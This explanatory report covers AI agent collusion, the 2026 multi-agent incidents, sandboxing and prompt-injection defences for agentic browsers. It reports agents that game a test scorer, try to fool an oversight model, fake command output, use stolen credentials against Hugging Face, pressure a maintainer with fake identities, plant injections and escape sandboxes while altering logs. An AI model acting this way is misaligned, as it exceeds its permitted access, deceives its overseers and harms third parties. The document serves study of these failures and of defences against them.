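*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) showed, more or less by accident, that markets known to be honest may be hard to find. It simulated 50 markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, all using DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. In ten of the markets, nobody had arranged any collusion. In the other 40, two sellers had been told that they shared a bonus based on their combined profit, and in 20 of those they also had a covert code.

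A monitor based on Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages in each market and flagged suspected collusion. It flagged 35 of the 40 markets with an arrangement (88%) and 9 of the 10 without one (90%), so its flags did not help distinguish the two groups. When it read only the messages of one member of the pair, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

The nine flags may not all have been false alarms. The sellers in those markets openly discussed price floors without being told to, and some of them may well have been colluding in the ordinary sense, as the agents in Anthropic's game did. But the monitor never identified the pair with the secret arrangement in any market. It may be adequate for finding sellers who discuss prices openly but useless for finding those who hide their discussions.

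Denamganaï proposes testing behaviour instead. If a message contains a code that depends on its exact wording, rewording it without changing its meaning should alter the intended partner's reaction but not that of an uninvolved agent in the same position. The test replays a recorded situation many times with the original and the reworded message, for the partner and for a copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions and notes.

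For example, suppose the partner lowers its price in 80% of replays with the original message and 20% with the reworded one, and otherwise keeps it the same. Its behaviour has changed by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the outsider lowers its price half the time in both cases, its behaviour has changed by 0, so the gap between partner and outsider is 0.6. The table shows the gaps in the experiment after correcting for random variation, a correction that can push a value slightly below zero.

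| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Flagged by the message monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, one seller states its plans openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Covert code, stated plans agree with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 (with the row below) |
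| Covert code, stated plans contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 (with the row above) |

The test separated the groups with a code from the groups without one. But each gap combines 40 replayed hours from ten markets, so the intervals don't give the rate at which the test would wrongly flag a single pair of sellers. The test also detects codes rather than collusion itself. It found nothing in the markets with only a shared bonus, where the sellers had a motive to collude but no code, and it could flag two agents that use a harmless shorthand.

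The experiment favoured the test in other ways. A script wrote the coded messages, rewording them destroyed the code, and the colluders didn't know about the test. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a code when an agent follows one, but not that agents would invent such codes or that the method would catch colluders who prepared for it.

The test also needs more access than most outsiders have. The investigator must have the partner's recorded prompts and be able to run the same model again, though they don't need to see the model's internal workings. In this experiment, the partner's notes mentioned the code in every sampled hour of the original coded markets, so an investigator with those prompts could have read about it there. Replaying would be more useful if agents had developed a convention that nobody wrote down. A buyer's agent comparing four identical prices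 of $899 has neither the prompts nor the sellers' costs, and can't tell from the prices whether the sellers have colluded.

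## What did the incidents of 2026 show about agents acting together?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had expected the agents to work separately, but they colluded against it, rather than against buyers in a market. Investigators could later read the agents' messages and much of their reasoning, which a buyer who suspects price-fixing can't do.

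On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text.

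### An impossible test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was told to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success, using only a particular flaw in a program. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability.

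About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that at least one model had solved.

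### How the agents found one another

The sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, which supplied software packages. Agents could leave text there that other agents could read. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

OpenAI missed several chances to intervene, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. An internal team saw activity on the board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the board, but decided the test could continue. The agents' traffic made Artifactory fail on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood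 how significant the board was.

The agents had a new board by the next day. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas, and within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### From the scorer to Hugging Face

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. METR believes the agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second model would read their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this second model, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

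Hundreds of agents divided up the work. One agent with a large budget became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter their own records or find out how the scorer worked.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About 700 agents took part in total, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

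Early on 12 July, many agents abruptly stopped, for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent probably couldn't have. For example, the scorer runs only after an agent has finished, so an agent normally can't learn anything by watching it. With the board, an agent could leave behind a program that reported on the scorer to agents that were still running. One such program revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Still, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR can't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

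### What were the agents looking for?

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR says they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%.

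METR's account seems more likely. The agents could already produce the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been little use to them. But the percentages are rough. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The labels also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

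The difference affects what a developer should fix, because keeping answers away from agents would stop them from copying the answers but not from learning how to deceive the scorer.

METR's and OpenAI's accounts also seem to conflict over tampering. METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the output of one of its own commands. All were small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the records METR received. If they don't differ, an overseer who relies on the logs could miss what an agent did.

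### Why did so many join?

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. Persistence helps an agent solve hard problems, but on an impossible task it leads the agent to try more and more unauthorised routes.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified the attack with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

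A few agents objected. One refused to join because it judged the attack malicious. When another asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, a third vetoed the request as social engineering. The email was never sent, as far as METR could tell, but the agents kept using stolen credentials.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task, and with it their chance of passing, but might teach the others something. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Many of the volunteers had already concluded that they couldn't pass, which made volunteering less of a sacrifice. Another agent cancelled its experiment when it judged the risk to its own task too high.

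### Accounts left for the next agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a smaller case of unsanctioned cooperation the same month. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent.

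In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. The agent also planted instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them, which was indirect prompt injection with an agent as the attacker.

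One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing the accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The agents did not need a private channel to coordinate.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed the people they contacted were part of a fictional test. It planned an independent review by METR.

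### Does safety in one agent carry over to a group?

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the safety of individual agents often doesn't carry over to the group, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had warned. For example, a group may be hard to monitor even if each member is easy to monitor. Anderson argues that at OpenAI, the group made individual agents' failures worse by giving the agents new techniques and an excuse to continue.

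His clearest example is a different incident, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group used Claude for espionage. The hackers had one instance of Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other instances carried out. Checking each task separately did not reveal the campaign's purpose. This is good evidence that checking agents one at a time can fail, but people chose the goal and arranged the agents to achieve it.

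The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence for the claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group, because many of its agents were already misbehaving. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. Over 90% of this unusual minority joined the attack, but that doesn't show how many of the other agents would have joined if someone had shown them the board.

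A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a shared board, and compare how often they attack outsiders. It should include agents with solvable tasks, to see whether the board can draw agents into attacks when they weren't already looking for a shortcut. METR couldn't run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The test conditions also limit what the attack shows about ordinary products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product instructions and harness could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but these measures would plausibly have prevented much of the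 harm.

Even a hundredfold improvement can be too little for a large group, though. If one agent in 1,000 would start an unauthorised message board, about ten in a group of 10,000 would do so. If safeguards made this 100 times rarer, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one agent did, and one board may be enough if other agents are willing to use it. Testing a few hundred agents individually would probably not reveal the problem.

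### Do copies fail together?

Copies of a model often make the same ordinary choices, and Anderson argues that they are also likely to misbehave in the same situations. Developers often look for a model that secretly pursues the same bad goal everywhere. He thinks they underestimate the danger from a model that misbehaves only in certain circumstances, which thousands of copies may encounter at once.

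METR's records support this to some extent. Agents started two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent behind the later one didn't know about the earlier one. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. These similarities can't come from one agent copying another. Most of the attack is harder to interpret because the agents were reading the same messages and might have acted alike even if they had been different models.

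He concludes that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, preferably from a different family. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this.

Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit help. The Hugging Face attack offers little support for this, as he partly concedes. The agents' methods became much more extreme, but their goal was still to pass a test.

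### Did training teach agents to defer to one another?

OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to sub-agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes that they generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. When it reviewed past training runs, it found that agents had sometimes used such channels even with the official tool switched off, and that training had reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

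According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training as sub-agents was an important reason its agents deferred to other agents. An agent that learns to accept tasks from a coordinator might also accept them from a stranger on a message board. This is consistent with some agents taking assignments from the board and sacrificing their own tasks. But METR labelled a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining in only 25 of the 100 agents, and the scorer as a reason in 97. Most agents seem to have had their own reason to join, though deference may have made them easier to organise.

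A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the improvised channels directly. If a note from another agent helps an agent finish a task, training makes leaving and reading notes more likely, whether or not the model ever worked as a sub-agent. Anderson would worry more about a general strategy that models learned in reinforcement learning because it was useful than about a side effect of sub-agent training. The AISI case doesn't settle the question because Anthropic probably trains its models as sub-agents too, though Anderson couldn't confirm this. Developers could test the two explanations by training two otherwise identical models, one with sub-agent tasks and one without, and giving each an impossible task and a note from a stranger.

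## What do sandboxes and website separation stop?

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026 from sandboxes that, according to OpenAI (2026), gave them no direct internet access. A sandbox confines the running agent, while the browser's same-origin policy separates websites. Both work outside the model, so unlike training, they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the risk of deploying an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training has made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to grant a year earlier. A good boundary limits the damage when training fails.

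### What a sandbox restricts

Developers usually build a sandbox from a container or a virtual machine. A container gives the agent a restricted view of the computer, but the agent still shares the operating system's kernel (the core that controls files, memory and devices) with other programs. A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system on simulated hardware, so the agent shares less with the rest of the computer and has fewer ways to escape.

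The developer then decides what the agent can reach. The laptop buyer's agent might get an empty folder for receipts and network access to three shops and the mail site. It might get no passwords, because a program outside the sandbox can add them to approved requests. If the agent serves a household, each person needs a separate session so the agent can't reveal one person's purchases to another.

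### Four agents under attack

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an operating system in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The model is like an untrusted user, its tools are like the commands available to that user, and the harness is like the kernel, which should check every command. They argue that an agent should stay secure even if an attacker controls its model, just as an operating system should stay secure even if someone tricks a user into running malicious software.

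Researchers tested four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw is the most popular and has many features. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The attacker could message the agent or supply a "skill", a package of third-party instructions and tools.

The researchers tried 16 attacks, such as stealing credentials and altering logs, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent.

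| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and commands | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

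Sandboxing made a large difference. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five attacks on its protected files, settings and credentials succeeded. Nanobot blocked all five, but only because the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one attack through because of small mistakes.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that correctly built sandboxing can block all the related attacks. Nanobot's result supports this, but the test was small, with five direct attacks and up to three tries at each. The researchers also left out attacks that chain several weaknesses, which a determined attacker would probably try.

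All four agents let one person extract another user's session, and all four sent unauthorised messages to other people. A sandbox around the whole agent can't stop one user from getting another's data, because all the users' data is inside the sandbox. In the household example, a flatmate might get the shared agent to reveal a login code it had just read for the laptop buyer.

Changing the model didn't help much. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open model. Most of the IronClaw attacks also worked with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, though some needed new wording. The attempt to steal another user's data failed against GPT-5.5 within the researchers' token budget.

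Stricter settings might have stopped more of the attacks. The researchers mostly used the recommended defaults because they expect ordinary users to do so, and they argue that people shouldn't need an expert to make a product safe. Their argument seems right for an agent with access to someone's mail and payment card.

### Agents that escape

A sandbox also has to withstand the agent inside it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) mentions that models from OpenAI and other leading developers escaped sandboxes during testing. OpenAI says its earlier models stopped when they reached a sandbox's limits, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. A sandbox may therefore seem secure for years because no model has tried hard enough to find its gaps.

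*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) attributes escapes from containers and virtual machines to misconfigurations and software bugs. It cites an October 2026 OpenAI report of several escapes during training, and says that some agents hid their actions by disabling monitoring and altering logs. An agent can escape a misconfigured sandbox without exploiting a bug, by using a connection that the developer left open by mistake.

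The Airlock design limits what an agent gains by escaping its sandbox. Many sandboxes rely on a supervisor, a program that checks the agent's requests, handles credentials and keeps a log. If an agent takes over the operating system the supervisor runs on, it can change the rules and delete the evidence. Airlock therefore puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor's hardware isolates from each other and from the rest of the computer.

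The agent's virtual machine has no network connection or disk of its own. When the agent tries to open a shop's website, this happens:

1. The agent's machine passes the request to the supervisor's machine, which controls its access to networks and files.
2. The supervisor checks the request against the user's list of permitted destinations.
3. If the site is on the list, the supervisor's machine records the connection in a remote log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.
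4. The supervisor opens the connection and replaces any fake credential the agent supplied with the real one.

An agent that takes over its whole virtual machine can still reach only the permitted sites. It can't read the stored credentials directly or change the log. These guarantees hold only if the hardware, its basic software and the supervisor's machine are secure.

The researchers ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each. Airlock raised the average completion time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and the remote log raised it to 95.0. These figures are approximate because the researchers used a development board that imitates the necessary Arm hardware, which no commercial processor had yet. The experiments measured speed rather than resistance to attack, so the argument that Airlock is secure is based on its design.

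Stronger sandboxes can cause much more than a few seconds of delay. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards for research environments took substantial engineering work, was very expensive and delayed its research.

Suppose the laptop buyer's agent runs under Airlock and reads a hostile review containing an instruction to send the user's mail to an unknown server. The supervisor blocks the connection because the server isn't on the allowed list. But if the instruction is to paste the mail into the shop's public review form, a rule that lets the agent submit forms to the shop would also allow this.

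### How an agent carries data between websites

Under the same-origin policy, even the http and https versions of the same shop page have different origins, so a script on one can't read the other.

The same-origin policy doesn't restrict what users do themselves. Someone can copy a login code from an email and paste it into a shop's form, because the browser treats user input as intentional. The same applies when an agent does this for the user. The code enters the agent's context when it reads the mail tab, and when the agent types the code into the shop's tab, the browser handles it as ordinary user input. No script has read another origin's data, so the policy doesn't block the transfer.

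An agent can also leak data this way without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that displays another site inside a frame. If the user asks the agent to summarise the page in a text box, the summary may include private information from the frame, which the outer site will then receive. In tests of five agentic browsers and six models, data frequently crossed between origins without authorisation, both with and without an attack.

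### What seven browsers allow

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers and browser extensions in January and February 2026. The agents' behavior varied widely between products. The table gives the results for Atlas in Agent Mode.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads hidden passwords |
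|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Atlas, Chrome, Claude and Comet could read frames from other sites and also type into pages. This combination lets a successful injection get around the same-origin policy, because the agent can read private data on one site and enter it on another. Edge's agent could read every open tab but couldn't type the information into a form. Firefox's agent received a page's text only when the user pressed a button to summarise it, and the user could see exactly what the browser sent.

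Claude for Chrome was riskier because it could also run its own code on any page, including inside frames from other sites. It could do this because it was an extension with permission to access every site. A hostile page that took control of the extension would gain powers that browsers normally deny to websites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the full theft only on Atlas. They used an outer page to steal data from a frame inside it, and also used a frame to steal data from the page around it. The second attack is more realistic because many sensitive sites refuse to load inside another site's page. For example, a hostile advert on a shop's checkout page might get the agent to reveal the buyer's address.

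The researchers showed that the agents in Chrome, Claude and Comet had the abilities the attack required, but they had no working injection for them. They didn't try to develop sophisticated injections, so the lack of a working one is little evidence that those agents are safe. OpenAI declined even the Atlas report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. Some agents refused to follow a page's instructions because of how their models behaved, not because the browser prevented it. In such cases, the separation between websites depends on the model resisting injection.

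*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Its April 2026 web summary only advises caution, especially with Claude for Chrome. The milder advice seems more reasonable because the risk depends so much on the product. An agent that summarises one page and can't act is much less dangerous than one that can use all of the user's accounts.

### Four trust zones

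Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's chat, the servers that run its model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It describes four ways in which data can cross between zones and cause harm:

- Untrusted text enters the chat, for example when the agent reads a hostile review.
- Private data from a website enters the chat, for example when the agent reads a login code. If another company runs the model, the data also reaches that company's servers.
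- Data from the chat changes something on a website or in the browser, such as which account the user is logged in to.
- Data from the chat leaves in a request to the internet.

In one Trail of Bits demonstration, a web page got an agent to log the user in to the attacker's account without the user noticing. If this happened on a shop's website, the laptop buyer might save an address and card number there, believing the account was their own. The attack would work without the agent reading any private data.

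### Browsing without the user's logins

The simplest remedy is to keep the agent out of the user's accounts. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's browsing tools in a separate browser that doesn't have the user's cookies, history or saved data. A hostile page can still make the agent visit the user's mail site, but the site will show only a login page.

Trail of Bits gives no measured success rate for this separation, which also limits what the agent can do. The laptop buyer's agent could compare prices but couldn't fetch the login code or pay from the buyer's account. When the agent needs access, Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in within the separate browser. But if the buyer logs in to both the mail site and the shop there, the agent can again carry data between them. A hostile review could still mislead a logged-out agent into recommending a bad laptop.

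Trail of Bits also proposes an extended same-origin policy, which limits an agent's requests based on the number of origins it has read from in a conversation. With none, the agent can make any request. With one, it can make requests only to that origin. With two or more, it can make none, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

This rule would stop a shop page from sending the agent to the user's mailbox. It would also make comparison shopping nearly impossible, since the agent couldn't open a second shop after reading the first. Trail of Bits treats search results as coming from several origins, so taken literally, the rule would let the agent search for laptops but not open any of the results. Trail of Bits says the idea needs more research.

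### Asking before data crosses

A less restrictive version asks the user before data moves between websites. Wang and colleagues built such a system, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to the text the agent writes. Before the agent enters text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, the agent can continue only if the user approves.

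SOPGuard stopped every unauthorised transfer on Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks didn't change significantly, but the agent took 2.07–5.79% longer, which would add about 6 to 17 seconds to a five-minute task.

But the rate of zero depends on the user, because a transfer the user approves counts as authorised. If a tired user approves nine out of ten requests without reading them, about nine out of ten attacks that trigger a request will succeed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research which found that people don't reliably notice security warnings and become careless when they see too many.

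SOPGuard could produce many of these requests. Suppose the laptop buyer asks the agent to copy specifications from ten shops into an online notebook. The specifications are public, but each comes from a different origin than the notebook, so the user might have to approve ten harmless transfers.

SOPGuard also doesn't intervene when data stays within one website. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent could post private account information in a public comment on the same site. At the laptop shop, a hostile review could make the agent copy the buyer's address from the account page into a public review, and SOPGuard would allow this because both pages have the same origin.

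Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard with five leading models and 56 attacks in a simulated web of 28 linked sites. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose the model's output whenever its input included untrusted text. The figures therefore show what SOPGuard lets through when the model doesn't resist, and don't estimate how often real attacks would work.

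Zverev and colleagues also propose a competing defence, and their attacks included harmful actions that SOPGuard wasn't built to stop. Their criticism is still sound, because the browser's same-origin policy assumes that a website can be trusted with its own data. But a shop page can contain private account details next to reviews by strangers.

### Rules for web requests

A browser could also restrict what an agent does on each site. This is hard to do by restricting clicks, because a click in the same place might open a review on one page and place an order on another. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped an agent from going directly to the news site Hacker News, but it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

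CELLMATE instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. Pressing a checkout button produces a request to place an order, however the agent reached the button. Each website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests the site accepts and what each one does. A model then selects the rules that fit the user's task, and the browser blocks any request that breaks them.

For the laptop errand, the rules might let the agent read mail but not send it, and place an order of up to $900 at a named shop. If a hostile review contained an instruction to forward the user's mail, the browser would block the request to send it, even if the agent had fully accepted the instruction. The user wouldn't have to approve anything at that moment.

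CELLMATE blocked the injection attacks in WASP, a benchmark that places malicious instructions in posts on legitimate websites. It slowed the agent by 7.25–15%. The best models chose the right rules for a task more than 94% of the time. The wrong rules could block a legitimate purchase or let an attacker do more.

WASP is a limited test because each of its tasks uses only one website. The laptop buyer's agent needs suitable rules for several shops and the mail site, and each of those sites has to publish an accurate sitemap. Meng and colleagues expect websites to do this to protect their customers, just as websites already publish other security rules. This seems plausible for a bank or a large shop, but less so for an unknown seller offering one unusually cheap laptop.

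An agent can also get around the rules through another AI system. When Atlas got Amazon's assistant Rufus to place an order, a rule on checkout requests might not have stopped it. If Amazon's own servers placed the order, the browser may have sent only a chat message. To cover such orders, the sitemap would need to list messages to the assistant as a way to spend money.

### Limiting which sites the agent can use

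In Chrome, Google limits the agent to websites relevant to its task, using a feature called Agent Origin Sets. An agent shopping for a laptop has no reason to open the user's bank or medical records, so leaving those sites out reduces what a hostile page can reach.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant, and whether a hostile page could influence the decision. In the laptop example, an attacker might write on a page that the buyer must confirm the order through a document-storage site. If this text affected Chrome's decision, the attacker would gain access to the buyer's files. Chrome with Gemini was one of the four agents with the abilities needed for a theft between sites, but the researchers didn't measure how much Agent Origin Sets would limit such a theft.

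Even a perfect decision about which sites are relevant would leave the shop and the mailbox connected, because the agent has to read the login code in the mailbox and type it into the shop's form. An attacker could still use this connection to get the buyer's mail. Claude for Chrome has a simpler measure that blocks the agent from sensitive sites such as banks. This reliably protects the bank account but doesn't help with sites the agent is allowed to use.

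### A bad purchase on a permitted site

Suppose the laptop buyer has a well-built sandbox and sensible rules for every site. The agent can visit one shop, read the login code and spend up to $900. A hostile review then persuades it to buy a slow, outdated laptop for $899. The buyer would never have approved this purchase, but the shop is on the permitted list, the order is within the limit, and no private data has gone to another website. Every check therefore passes, and the log records the purchase accurately.

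Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from Airlock's guarantees, and Meng and colleagues say that CELLMATE doesn't track whether untrusted text caused a request. The comparison with operating systems also fails when an agent misuses actions it is allowed to take. An operating system can stop one user from reading another's files, but it doesn't stop someone from spending their own money on a bad laptop. The agent's model may be an untrusted user, but it needs real authority to do its job.

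A boundary can still limit the loss. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed and the buyer's account holds $5,000. Without a spending limit, an attacker who can empty the account takes $100 per attempt on average. A $900 limit on the whole errand reduces that average to $18, but the limit can't be lower than the price of the laptop the buyer wants.

The buyer could tighten the rules by naming the exact laptop and seller. If the shop's requests identify the product, the browser could then block any other order. But the buyer would have to choose the laptop first, which is most of the work they wanted the agent to do.

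## Can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot redirect it?

Even with website separation and spending limits, a hijacked agent can still misuse whatever its rules permit. Some researchers have therefore redesigned the agent to limit what a page's text can influence, assuming that the model will sometimes follow instructions on a hostile page. The laptop buyer's agent has to read reviews, but they don't need to determine what it does next.

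Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if the model follows instructions on the page. A page can no longer give the agent a new goal, but it can still give the agent false information. The stricter designs also prevent a lot of legitimate work.

### One model plans and another reads

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the basic pattern, which splits the agent between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and controls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the web pages and emails but has no tools.

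Ordinary software passes material between the privileged model and the quarantined model. When the plan needs the price on a page, the software gives the page to the quarantined model and stores the answer under a name, such as `price_1`. The privileged model can use that name in its plan without seeing the answer.

Suppose a review contains an instruction to forward the user's mail. The quarantined model may well obey it but cannot open a mailbox, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the hostile text can only make an answer wrong, but the plan then uses that answer.

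Willison's pattern protects the control flow, meaning which steps the agent takes and in what order, but not the data flow, meaning the values those steps use. If the plan is to find a supplier's address in a document and send a contract there, the attacker only has to change the address. The agent then takes exactly the steps the user wanted but sends the contract to the attacker.

### Buying the laptop with CaMeL

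CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, also protects the values. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

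For the laptop errand, a simplified program might look like this, where `reader` is the quarantined model:

```
shops  = ["shop A", "shop B", "shop C"]
offers = [reader("Get each laptop's price and rating", open_page(s)) for s in shops]
best   = top_rated(offers, max_price=900)
code   = reader("Find the login code", latest_mail(sender=best.shop))
buy(best, login=code, address=user.address, limit=900)
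```

The privileged model writes all of this before the agent opens a single page. The errand then runs as follows:

1. The interpreter opens the three shop pages and labels their text as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model turns each page into a list of prices and ratings, which keep the untrusted label.
3. Ordinary code picks the best-rated laptop under $900. The choice depends on all the offers, so it inherits their labels.
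4. The quarantined model finds the login code, and the interpreter labels it as readable only by the user and that shop.
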